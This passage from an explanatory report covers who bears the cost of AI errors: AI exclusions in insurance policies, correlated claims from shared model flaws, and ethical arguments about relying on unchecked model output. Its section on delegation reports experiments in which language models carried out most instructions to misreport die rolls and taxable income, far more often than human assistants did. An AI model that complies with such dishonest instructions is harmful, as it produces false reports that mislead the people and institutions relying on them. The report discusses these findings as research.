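The phrase "arising out of" will also cause disputes. If a contractor uses AI for only one cost estimate on a job, an insurer might still reject a claim to which that estimate contributed. The bicycle maker's managers would argue that their fault was failing to check a figure, which would have been just as wrong if a person had invented it. The insurer would answer that the false figure would not have existed without the model. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* says that courts generally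 read exclusions narrowly, and that insurers may have to defend a case in which only some of the allegations involve AI. As of July 2026 there was no leading ruling on these exclusions, according to Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

### How many policies contain them

Insurers in the United States generally file new policy wording with state regulators. The best available count of generative AI exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. It found 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Of these, 2,369 were already in force. They affected several kinds of insurance, including errors and omissions (E&O).

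The headline of a later article by Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, is misleading because the figure counts filings, not policies. One insurer that files the same wording in 40 states may account for 40 records, and a filing only allows the insurer to use the wording. The records in force average fewer than 50 per state. Still, by April the large insurers Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own versions.

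It is uncertain whether nearly all insurers will adopt the ISO exclusions. George Lewin-Smith, a founder of the AI insurance company Testudo, expected 95% of insurers to use them immediately, but his company sells insurance to replace the cover they remove. In July 2026, Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expects insurers to quickly add some kind of AI exclusion to most types of insurance, but thinks competition may hold some back, since nearly every business now uses AI and could buy its policy elsewhere.

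Less is known about absolute exclusions in D&O policies, which matter most here. Fenwick reports that several insurers have introduced them, and the law firm Lathrop GPM writes that AI exclusions are "not yet universal". John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Fenwick warns that insurers can also narrow cover without adding a clause labelled as an AI exclusion, so a board should read its own policy, including the definitions.

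### Policies sold for AI errors

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of American insurance agents, describes the policy that Testudo planned to sell through the Lloyd's of London market. It pays for claims over:

- an outsider's financial loss from errors or misstatements in AI output
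- defamation or infringement of intellectual property
- injury or property damage from relying on or interacting with AI output
- accidental disclosure of protected data

The policy is meant for firms that use other companies' AI systems, and Testudo would not initially insure the developers. A consultancy could claim on it if a client lost money because of an invented source, as could an airline whose chatbot misled many customers about refunds. The bicycle maker could not, because the financial loss must fall on a third party. Big “I” does not give the maximum payout. A buyer would need to know it, because a €2 million limit would cover only a tenth of a client's €20 million claim.

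Armilla, which also works with Lloyd's, and the reinsurer Munich Re offer AI cover too. But Rosanes reports that, as of August 2026, no "admitted" product replaced the cover that the exclusions remove. An admitted insurer is licensed by the state, and if it fails, a state fund generally pays at least part of its customers' claims. By contrast, firms could already buy separate cyber insurance when insurers excluded cyberattacks from general policies.

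A large firm can also set up its own insurance company, called a captive, and Fenwick suggests using one to fill gaps between policies. A captive helps the firm save for losses and spread them over several years, but the firm's shareholders still bear them.

### Can insurers do a regulator's job?

Insurers could make firms more careful without any new law. A fire insurer that charges less for buildings with sprinklers gives owners a reason to install them. In the earlier acquisition example, a €10,000 check cut the chance of a €2 million loss from 5% to 1%. If an insurer covered that loss, the check would reduce the expected payout from €100,000 to €20,000. If the insurer passed on even a quarter of that €80,000 saving through a lower premium, the firm would save more than it spent on the check.

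This works only if the insurer can tell which firms check. Otherwise careful and careless firms pay the same premium, and insurance weakens the incentive to check. Lathrop GPM expects insurers to examine companies' AI use more closely at renewal, but Testudo advertised its policy as free of "invasive, time-consuming audits". Berkley's exclusion does not reward care, because a firm with excellent controls loses the same cover as a firm with none. Firms that know about an exclusion do have more reason to be careful, because they bear more of their own losses. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, says that most brokers' clients have not checked their cover.

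Insurers also have little claims experience to base prices on. Suppose 1% of policyholders make a claim each year. To estimate that rate to within about 20%, an insurer needs roughly 100 claims, which means 10,000 policies for one year or 1,000 policies for ten. By then, providers will have replaced the models many times, and a new model can have a higher hallucination rate than the old one. Past lawsuits are of limited help because most, according to McMullin, have concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, not bad business advice.

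The hardest problem for insurers is that many of their customers may suffer from the same error. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a faulty AI inspection system that passes an entire run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims. That could happen within a single company, but if thousands of companies use the same model, a flaw in it could affect many of an insurer's customers at once.

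If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim, the insurer can expect ten claims a year, so each firm's premium must be at least €10,000. If the errors are independent, there will be 20 claims or fewer in more than 99% of years, and €20 million will nearly always be enough. If half of the risk instead comes from a flaw in the model that appears once in 40 years and affects a fifth of the firms, the average is still ten claims a year, but in the year of the flaw there would be about 200 claims, costing €200 million.

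Insuring more customers does not solve this. In this example, shared flaws alone give the average cost per customer a standard deviation of about €31,000, three times the premium, however many customers the insurer has. The insurer can limit its exposure by capping the total payout for one flaw or by insuring users of different models, but a cap leaves customers without full cover in the year they most need it.

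Not every error is shared this widely. Even one model can invent a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday, so two firms that ask about different markets are unlikely to get the same false figure. A faulty update that makes hundreds of customer service chatbots promise refunds is a much greater danger to an insurer. Fashionable advice could also mislead many firms at once, but they would mostly lose their own money, which liability insurance does not cover. Shared errors are therefore a stronger argument against insuring chatbots cheaply than against insuring directors who rely on a model for an acquisition.

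An insurer covering directors could start by requiring the company to record where each important figure came from and who checked it, which is a simpler condition than an audit of the model. This would reward the verification that providers' contracts already require. But under an absolute exclusion, the same record would prove that the company had used AI, and the insurer could cite it as a reason not to pay.

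## Is it wrong to rely on a tool known to err? The ethical arguments

Contracts and insurance policies determine who pays for a model's error, but a firm can comply with its contracts and the law and still wrong someone. The bicycle maker that opened a plant in Spain because of an invented sales figure legally owed its dismissed employees little for that mistake. Whether it treated them wrongly depends on what it knew, what it could have checked and whom it put at risk.

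*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation with the well-known argument that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. The conclusion follows if whoever makes such a decision must be accountable for it. But it only rules out handing the decision over to the computer. Managers who read a model's advice and then decide for themselves remain accountable, so anyone who objects to ordinary reliance has to find fault with how managers use the advice.

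### Recklessness: skipping a check the firm could afford

Applied to the bicycle maker, the argument from recklessness has four premises:

1. It is wrong to expose other people to a serious risk that one could mostly remove at little cost.
2. The company knew that generative models sometimes present falsehoods as facts.
3. Building a plant because of an unchecked figure exposed employees and suppliers to a serious risk.
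4. Looking for the survey behind the figure would have removed most of that risk at little cost.

Therefore the company acted wrongly.

The second premise is hard to deny when a provider's terms require customers to acknowledge that the tool's factual statements may be false. Recklessness means knowingly taking a risk, so a manager who had never heard of hallucinations would be negligent rather than reckless. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter on AI ethics, holds such a manager responsible too, because people have a duty to consider what can go wrong with the things they use.

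The fourth premise can be tested with the earlier figures. The chance of a serious error is 5%, and each check costs €10,000 and catches 80% of the remaining errors. A serious error costs employees, suppliers and the state €6.5 million. Even without counting the company's own €20 million loss, the first check spares outsiders an average of €260,000, the second €52,000 and the third €10,400. Each saving exceeds the cost of the check, so the company owed outsiders three checks.

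This premise is false for errors that a check would probably miss, such as overlooking a distributor. Missing that option might have been unimaginative, but not reckless.

Defenders of AI reply that human advisers also make mistakes, and that refusing a better adviser harms people too. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* argues that the more an AI system outperforms people in medicine, the stronger the moral reason to work with it or defer to it. Suppose a firm's analysts misjudge 15 of every 100 investment proposals and a model misjudges 10. If the firm refuses to use the model, it makes five more bad decisions per 100 proposals, and people will lose their jobs because of some of them.

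This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban the model, but it does not justify skipping the check. If a check catches half of the model's errors without overturning its sound judgements, only five bad decisions remain. The firm should then compare those five with the unchecked model's ten, not ten with fifteen. The reply also holds only if the model is the better adviser. Models have a mixed record in forecasting and simulations, so a firm would have to show this for its own kind of decision.

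The reply does establish that AI is not a special case. Using an unchecked figure from a tired analyst is just as wrong as using one from an AI tool if the risk and the effort of checking are the same. But an analyst can usually say where a figure came from and may sound hesitant when unsure, which gives a manager more clues about what to check.

The argument applies to Aesthetify, the beauty clinic whose chatbot invented specialist titles, because asking the chatbot one obvious question before launch would have taken almost no effort.

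### The responsibility gap: an error that nobody foresaw

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Nobody who builds or operates a learning machine can fully predict or control what it will do.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm it causes.

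Matthias explains that with an ordinary product, the operating instructions transfer control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. In his business example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted the delay.

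A language model's settings usually do not change during use, but its answer to a new question is also hard to predict. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) extends the argument to models that give advice. Developers, deployers and users can each blame the system's complexity to reduce their own responsibility, which the paper calls "mutual deflection".

Critics have disputed the premise about control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but is responsible for choosing to drive despite knowing the risk. Similarly, the bicycle maker could not foresee that the model would invent this particular figure, but it could foresee that the model might invent one. On this view, a gap in responsibility remains only when nobody could have foreseen even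 the kind of error.

Matthias's own footnotes also weaken the argument as applied to strategic decisions. Discussing a system that diagnoses lung cancer, he mentions the simple solution of having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this only because the system is meant for places that have no expert. A board considering a new factory usually has weeks or months to decide and can pay someone to check the figures, so it can adopt this solution.

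Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any such gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility to people, there is no gap. If we cannot, and machines are not fit to be blamed, then it would not be right to blame anyone, and the demand for a culprit is mistaken.

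The second half of the dilemma is less convincing. It shows that blaming someone would be unfair, but an employee who has lost a job may want an explanation more than someone to blame. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. He adapts the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. Punishing the driver would be wrong, but we would think badly of him if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. The driver owes the family an explanation, an acknowledgement of his part and an assurance that he took care.

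Kiener concludes that harm caused by AI leaves too many people responsible. For the Spanish plant, they could include the analyst who asked for the figure, the manager who presented it and the directors who approved the plan. The provider might have to answer too, since it could have made the model less likely to invent figures.

With so many people involved, it is hard to say how responsible each one is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares this to the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed nearly 200 people. Crew members had left the doors open and failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. The difficulty of dividing the responsibility did not mean that nobody was responsible.

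Firms often make this difficulty worse. *LAAF* (2026), a survey of accountability for language models, observes that organisations routinely deploy these models without naming an accountable person, recording how outputs were produced or giving people a way to seek redress. A firm that neglects these safeguards creates its own accountability gap and can hardly use it as an excuse.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that blaming people is not the only way to keep an error from happening again, since a programmer may be able to correct the system. That works if the fault lies in the software, but correcting the model's figure for cargo bikes would not teach the company's directors to ask for sources.

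The Hangzhou case about the invented university campus comes closest to a real gap, because the developer could hardly have tested for that error. But the developer knew its chatbot would sometimes be wrong, and by Kiener's standard it could owe the user an explanation even though it owed him no money.

### Moral crumple zones: blaming the person who signed

The public sometimes quickly blames the wrong person when an automated system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for such a failure despite having had little control over the system. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the system's reputation but harms the person.

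One argument rests on the principle that blame should match control, and on the claim that firms often have an employee approve a model's output without giving them the time, information or authority to correct it. If the output is wrong and that employee is blamed, they get more blame than they deserve, and the people who designed the process get less.

Elish's main examples come from industry and transport. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. This misled them and they made serious mistakes. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off, but attention soon turned to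 the safety driver, who faced possible criminal charges when Elish wrote.

People do not always blame the operator. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known, and because the operators could not have noticed the malfunction. Crumple zones are therefore most likely when a failure becomes public suddenly and someone was visibly in a position to prevent it. A faulty board paper signed by an analyst fits this description.

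But the analyst may have had days to review the paper, while the nuclear plant's operators had to react within minutes. Whether the analyst had enough time can be calculated. If a board paper contains 40 claims, each takes ten minutes to trace and the analyst has two hours, the analyst can check only 12. Whoever set the deadline therefore decided to leave 28 unchecked, even if the signature appears to cover all 40.

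The analyst still has a duty to be honest about how much of the AI's output was checked. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that sharing responsibility for AI output among developers, institutions and users does not dilute it. Users must still answer for presenting inadequately verified output as authoritative. An analyst who writes "I checked 12 of the 40 claims" has met that duty, and directors who approve the paper anyway accept the risk of errors in the other 28. Senior executives can seldom claim to be crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over, because they set the deadlines and can stop the plan.

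An Australian official found twelve faults in Deloitte's references but missed the invented books. If the department had blamed its failure on that one review, the official would have become a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

### Botshit: indifference to truth

Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer (2024), in *Beware of Botshit*, begin with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting. Liars know the truth and try to hide it, while bullshitters do not care whether what they say is true. A model that hallucinates is not lying, because it does not know the meaning of what it writes. The moral problem begins when a person uses its false text uncritically in their work, and Hannigan and colleagues call the result "botshit".

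Their article is mainly about managing risk, but it suggests a moral argument:

1. People who present a statement as fact imply that they have adequate grounds for it.
2. People who copy a model's statement without checking it lack adequate grounds.
3. Therefore they mislead their readers, whether or not they mean to.

Unlike the argument from recklessness, this one does not depend on a risk of serious harm. It also applies when the statement happens to be true. Suppose two analysts each copy an unchecked market figure into a board paper, and only one of the figures is right. By Hannigan and colleagues' definition, only the false figure is botshit. But both analysts gave their boards the wrong idea of how much they knew, so the one whose figure was right behaved no better than the other.

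The second premise is too strong, because a model's answer is some evidence. If a firm has found that a model is right 95% of the time about a certain kind of fact, the model's answer may be good enough for an informal chat about the market. Whether the evidence is adequate depends on the task. Hannigan and colleagues therefore distinguish four ways of working, based on how much accuracy matters and how easily someone can verify the answer.

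| | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is crucial | "Automated": a model pre-approves loan applications and a trained banker checks them | "Authenticated": a firm plans a large investment in a new industry and reviews every answer critically |
| Accuracy matters little | "Autonomous": a model handles simple tasks with little supervision | "Augmented": a manager collects ideas and develops the useful ones |

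Most strategic decisions belong in the "authenticated" group. Hannigan and colleagues recommend that firms commit to these decisions gradually and adapt as they learn more. The bicycle maker could have sold a few hundred bikes through Spanish shops before opening a plant. A trial that lost €200,000 and revealed the weak demand would have cost the company 1% of what the plant did.

One weakness of the framework is that text can move from one group to another. A manager may ask for a rough market figure while brainstorming, copy it into a plan and later present it to the board, without anyone having decided that it was reliable enough for a board paper. The manager could prevent this by marking the figure as unverified when it first appears.

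Hannigan and colleagues also cite research showing that people bullshit more when others expect them to have an opinion and nobody is likely to challenge it. Boards can therefore encourage botshit by demanding a figure for everything, much as benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage models to guess. If directors accept "we have no reliable estimate" as an answer, people have one less reason to invent a figure or copy one.

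The Air Canada chatbot's false promise, which Business Insider gives as an example of botshit, fits the definition poorly because no employee read the answer and passed it on. Deloitte's invented references are a better example because its staff put them into a report under the firm's name.

### Does delegating to AI make people less honest?

The managers in these arguments are careless, but AI could also make deliberate dishonesty easier. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first main study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the rest instructed a simple computer program to report them.

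| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing examples to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same percentages among those who delegated. Köbis and colleagues explain that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it.

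The fall to 15% may overstate how many people meant to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven settings, maximum accuracy, counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have had a 14% chance of being counted as honest. Relabelling the dial did not change the result. For a firm, the distinction may not matter much, because the reports were false whether people used the vague goal as cover or failed to see that it meant lying.

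Managers usually instruct a language model in ordinary words, and the results for such instructions were less dramatic. When 390 people wrote instructions for reporting the die rolls, about a quarter asked for some cheating. They did not clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from human assistants. In a similar experiment on declaring taxable income, where the tax went to the Red Cross, people intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human assistants to declare 85.0%.

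The larger difference was in compliance with dishonest instructions. Human assistants carried out about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though complying earned them money. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% in the die-roll experiment and 60% in the tax experiment. About 14 in every 100 people asked the machine to cheat fully on the die rolls. At these rates, models would produce about 13 fully dishonest reports per 100 people, and human assistants four to six. A firm that replaces junior staff with a model may therefore lose people who would have refused a dishonest order.

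Köbis and colleagues also added warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about honesty did little to stop the three newer models from cheating on the die rolls. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's request. This suggests a firm should prohibit specific acts, such as overstating a forecast to win approval, instead of asking its models to be ethical.

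These experiments involved a few cents, strangers and models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often executives cheat. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, however, found that people could become more cooperative when they delegated to artificial agents in a game about a shared risk. It also cites an experiment on delegating to people, in which participants tended to choose the agents who would give the least away. The effect on honesty seems to depend on the task and on how people give their instructions, and delegating to people can also reduce honesty.

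Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT an open question about what to do if negotiations failed, which resembles setting a goal and leaving the method to the machine. But he read ChatGPT's plan and shared it, so the open question does not excuse what the company did next.

### What the firm owes people who never agreed to the risk

Careful and honest managers still expose other people to some risk. Employees, investors and customers rarely consent to decisions based on a model's output, but the lack of consent does not by itself make those decisions wrong. Bicycle makers, for example, do not ask their mechanics to approve each new market, and a general duty to obtain consent would stop most business decisions, with or without AI.

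A more modest principle is that a firm must be able to justify the risk to the people who bear it. What counts as a justification differs between the three groups.

Investors accept business risk in return for a share of the profits, and they can spread that risk across many companies. Someone who divides €10,000 equally among 50 companies has only €200 in each. Investors have agreed to bear the losses from honest misjudgements, but they can reasonably expect managers to find out whether a product has a market before building a factory to make it.

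Employees have a stronger complaint. They gain less from a successful expansion, and most have only one job, so they cannot spread their risk as a diversified investor can. Each of the 200 people the bicycle maker dismissed lost €15,000. The company therefore owes its employees more care than it owes a diversified investor, although under company law its directors owe their duties mainly to the company itself.

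Customers who ask a chatbot a question want a correct answer and are not sharing in a business venture. The firm saves money by having software answer them, and it would be unfair for the firm to keep the savings while customers bear the harm from the software's errors.

Disclosure can meet part of what the firm owes. People seem more willing to accept open use of AI than the secrecy around it might suggest. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports experiments in which participants delegated about 41% of their decisions to a language model when others could not tell. But they generally considered open delegation appropriate. These were games between strangers, so they cannot show how investors would react to an AI-assisted acquisition, but they give firms little reason to assume disclosure is unacceptable.

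Disclosure can justify a risk only if it comes before people take the risk, is specific and leaves them a reasonable alternative. A chatbot notice that it cannot confirm refunds, with the number of someone who can, meets all three conditions. A general notice that AI can make mistakes meets only the first. If a company discloses that nobody verifies the forecasts behind its expansion, an investor can sell the shares, provided there is a market for them, but a mechanic who works there can do very little except look for another job.

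Disclosure has little moral value if the person who makes it ignores the response. The Lanmar directors showed their ChatGPT plan to the co-owner it was aimed at, and carried on after he pointed out its central mistake.

Where disclosure is not enough, the firm has to take care beforehand and answer for the harm afterwards. By Kiener's standard, the bicycle maker would owe its former employees an explanation, an acknowledgement of its part and an assurance that it had been careful. It could give the first two, but it could not honestly say it had been careful, since nobody had looked for the survey. Kiener's account does not cover compensation. But the company saved €10,000 by skipping a check that would have spared others €260,000 on average, which is a good moral reason to offer the employees more than the legal minimum in severance pay.
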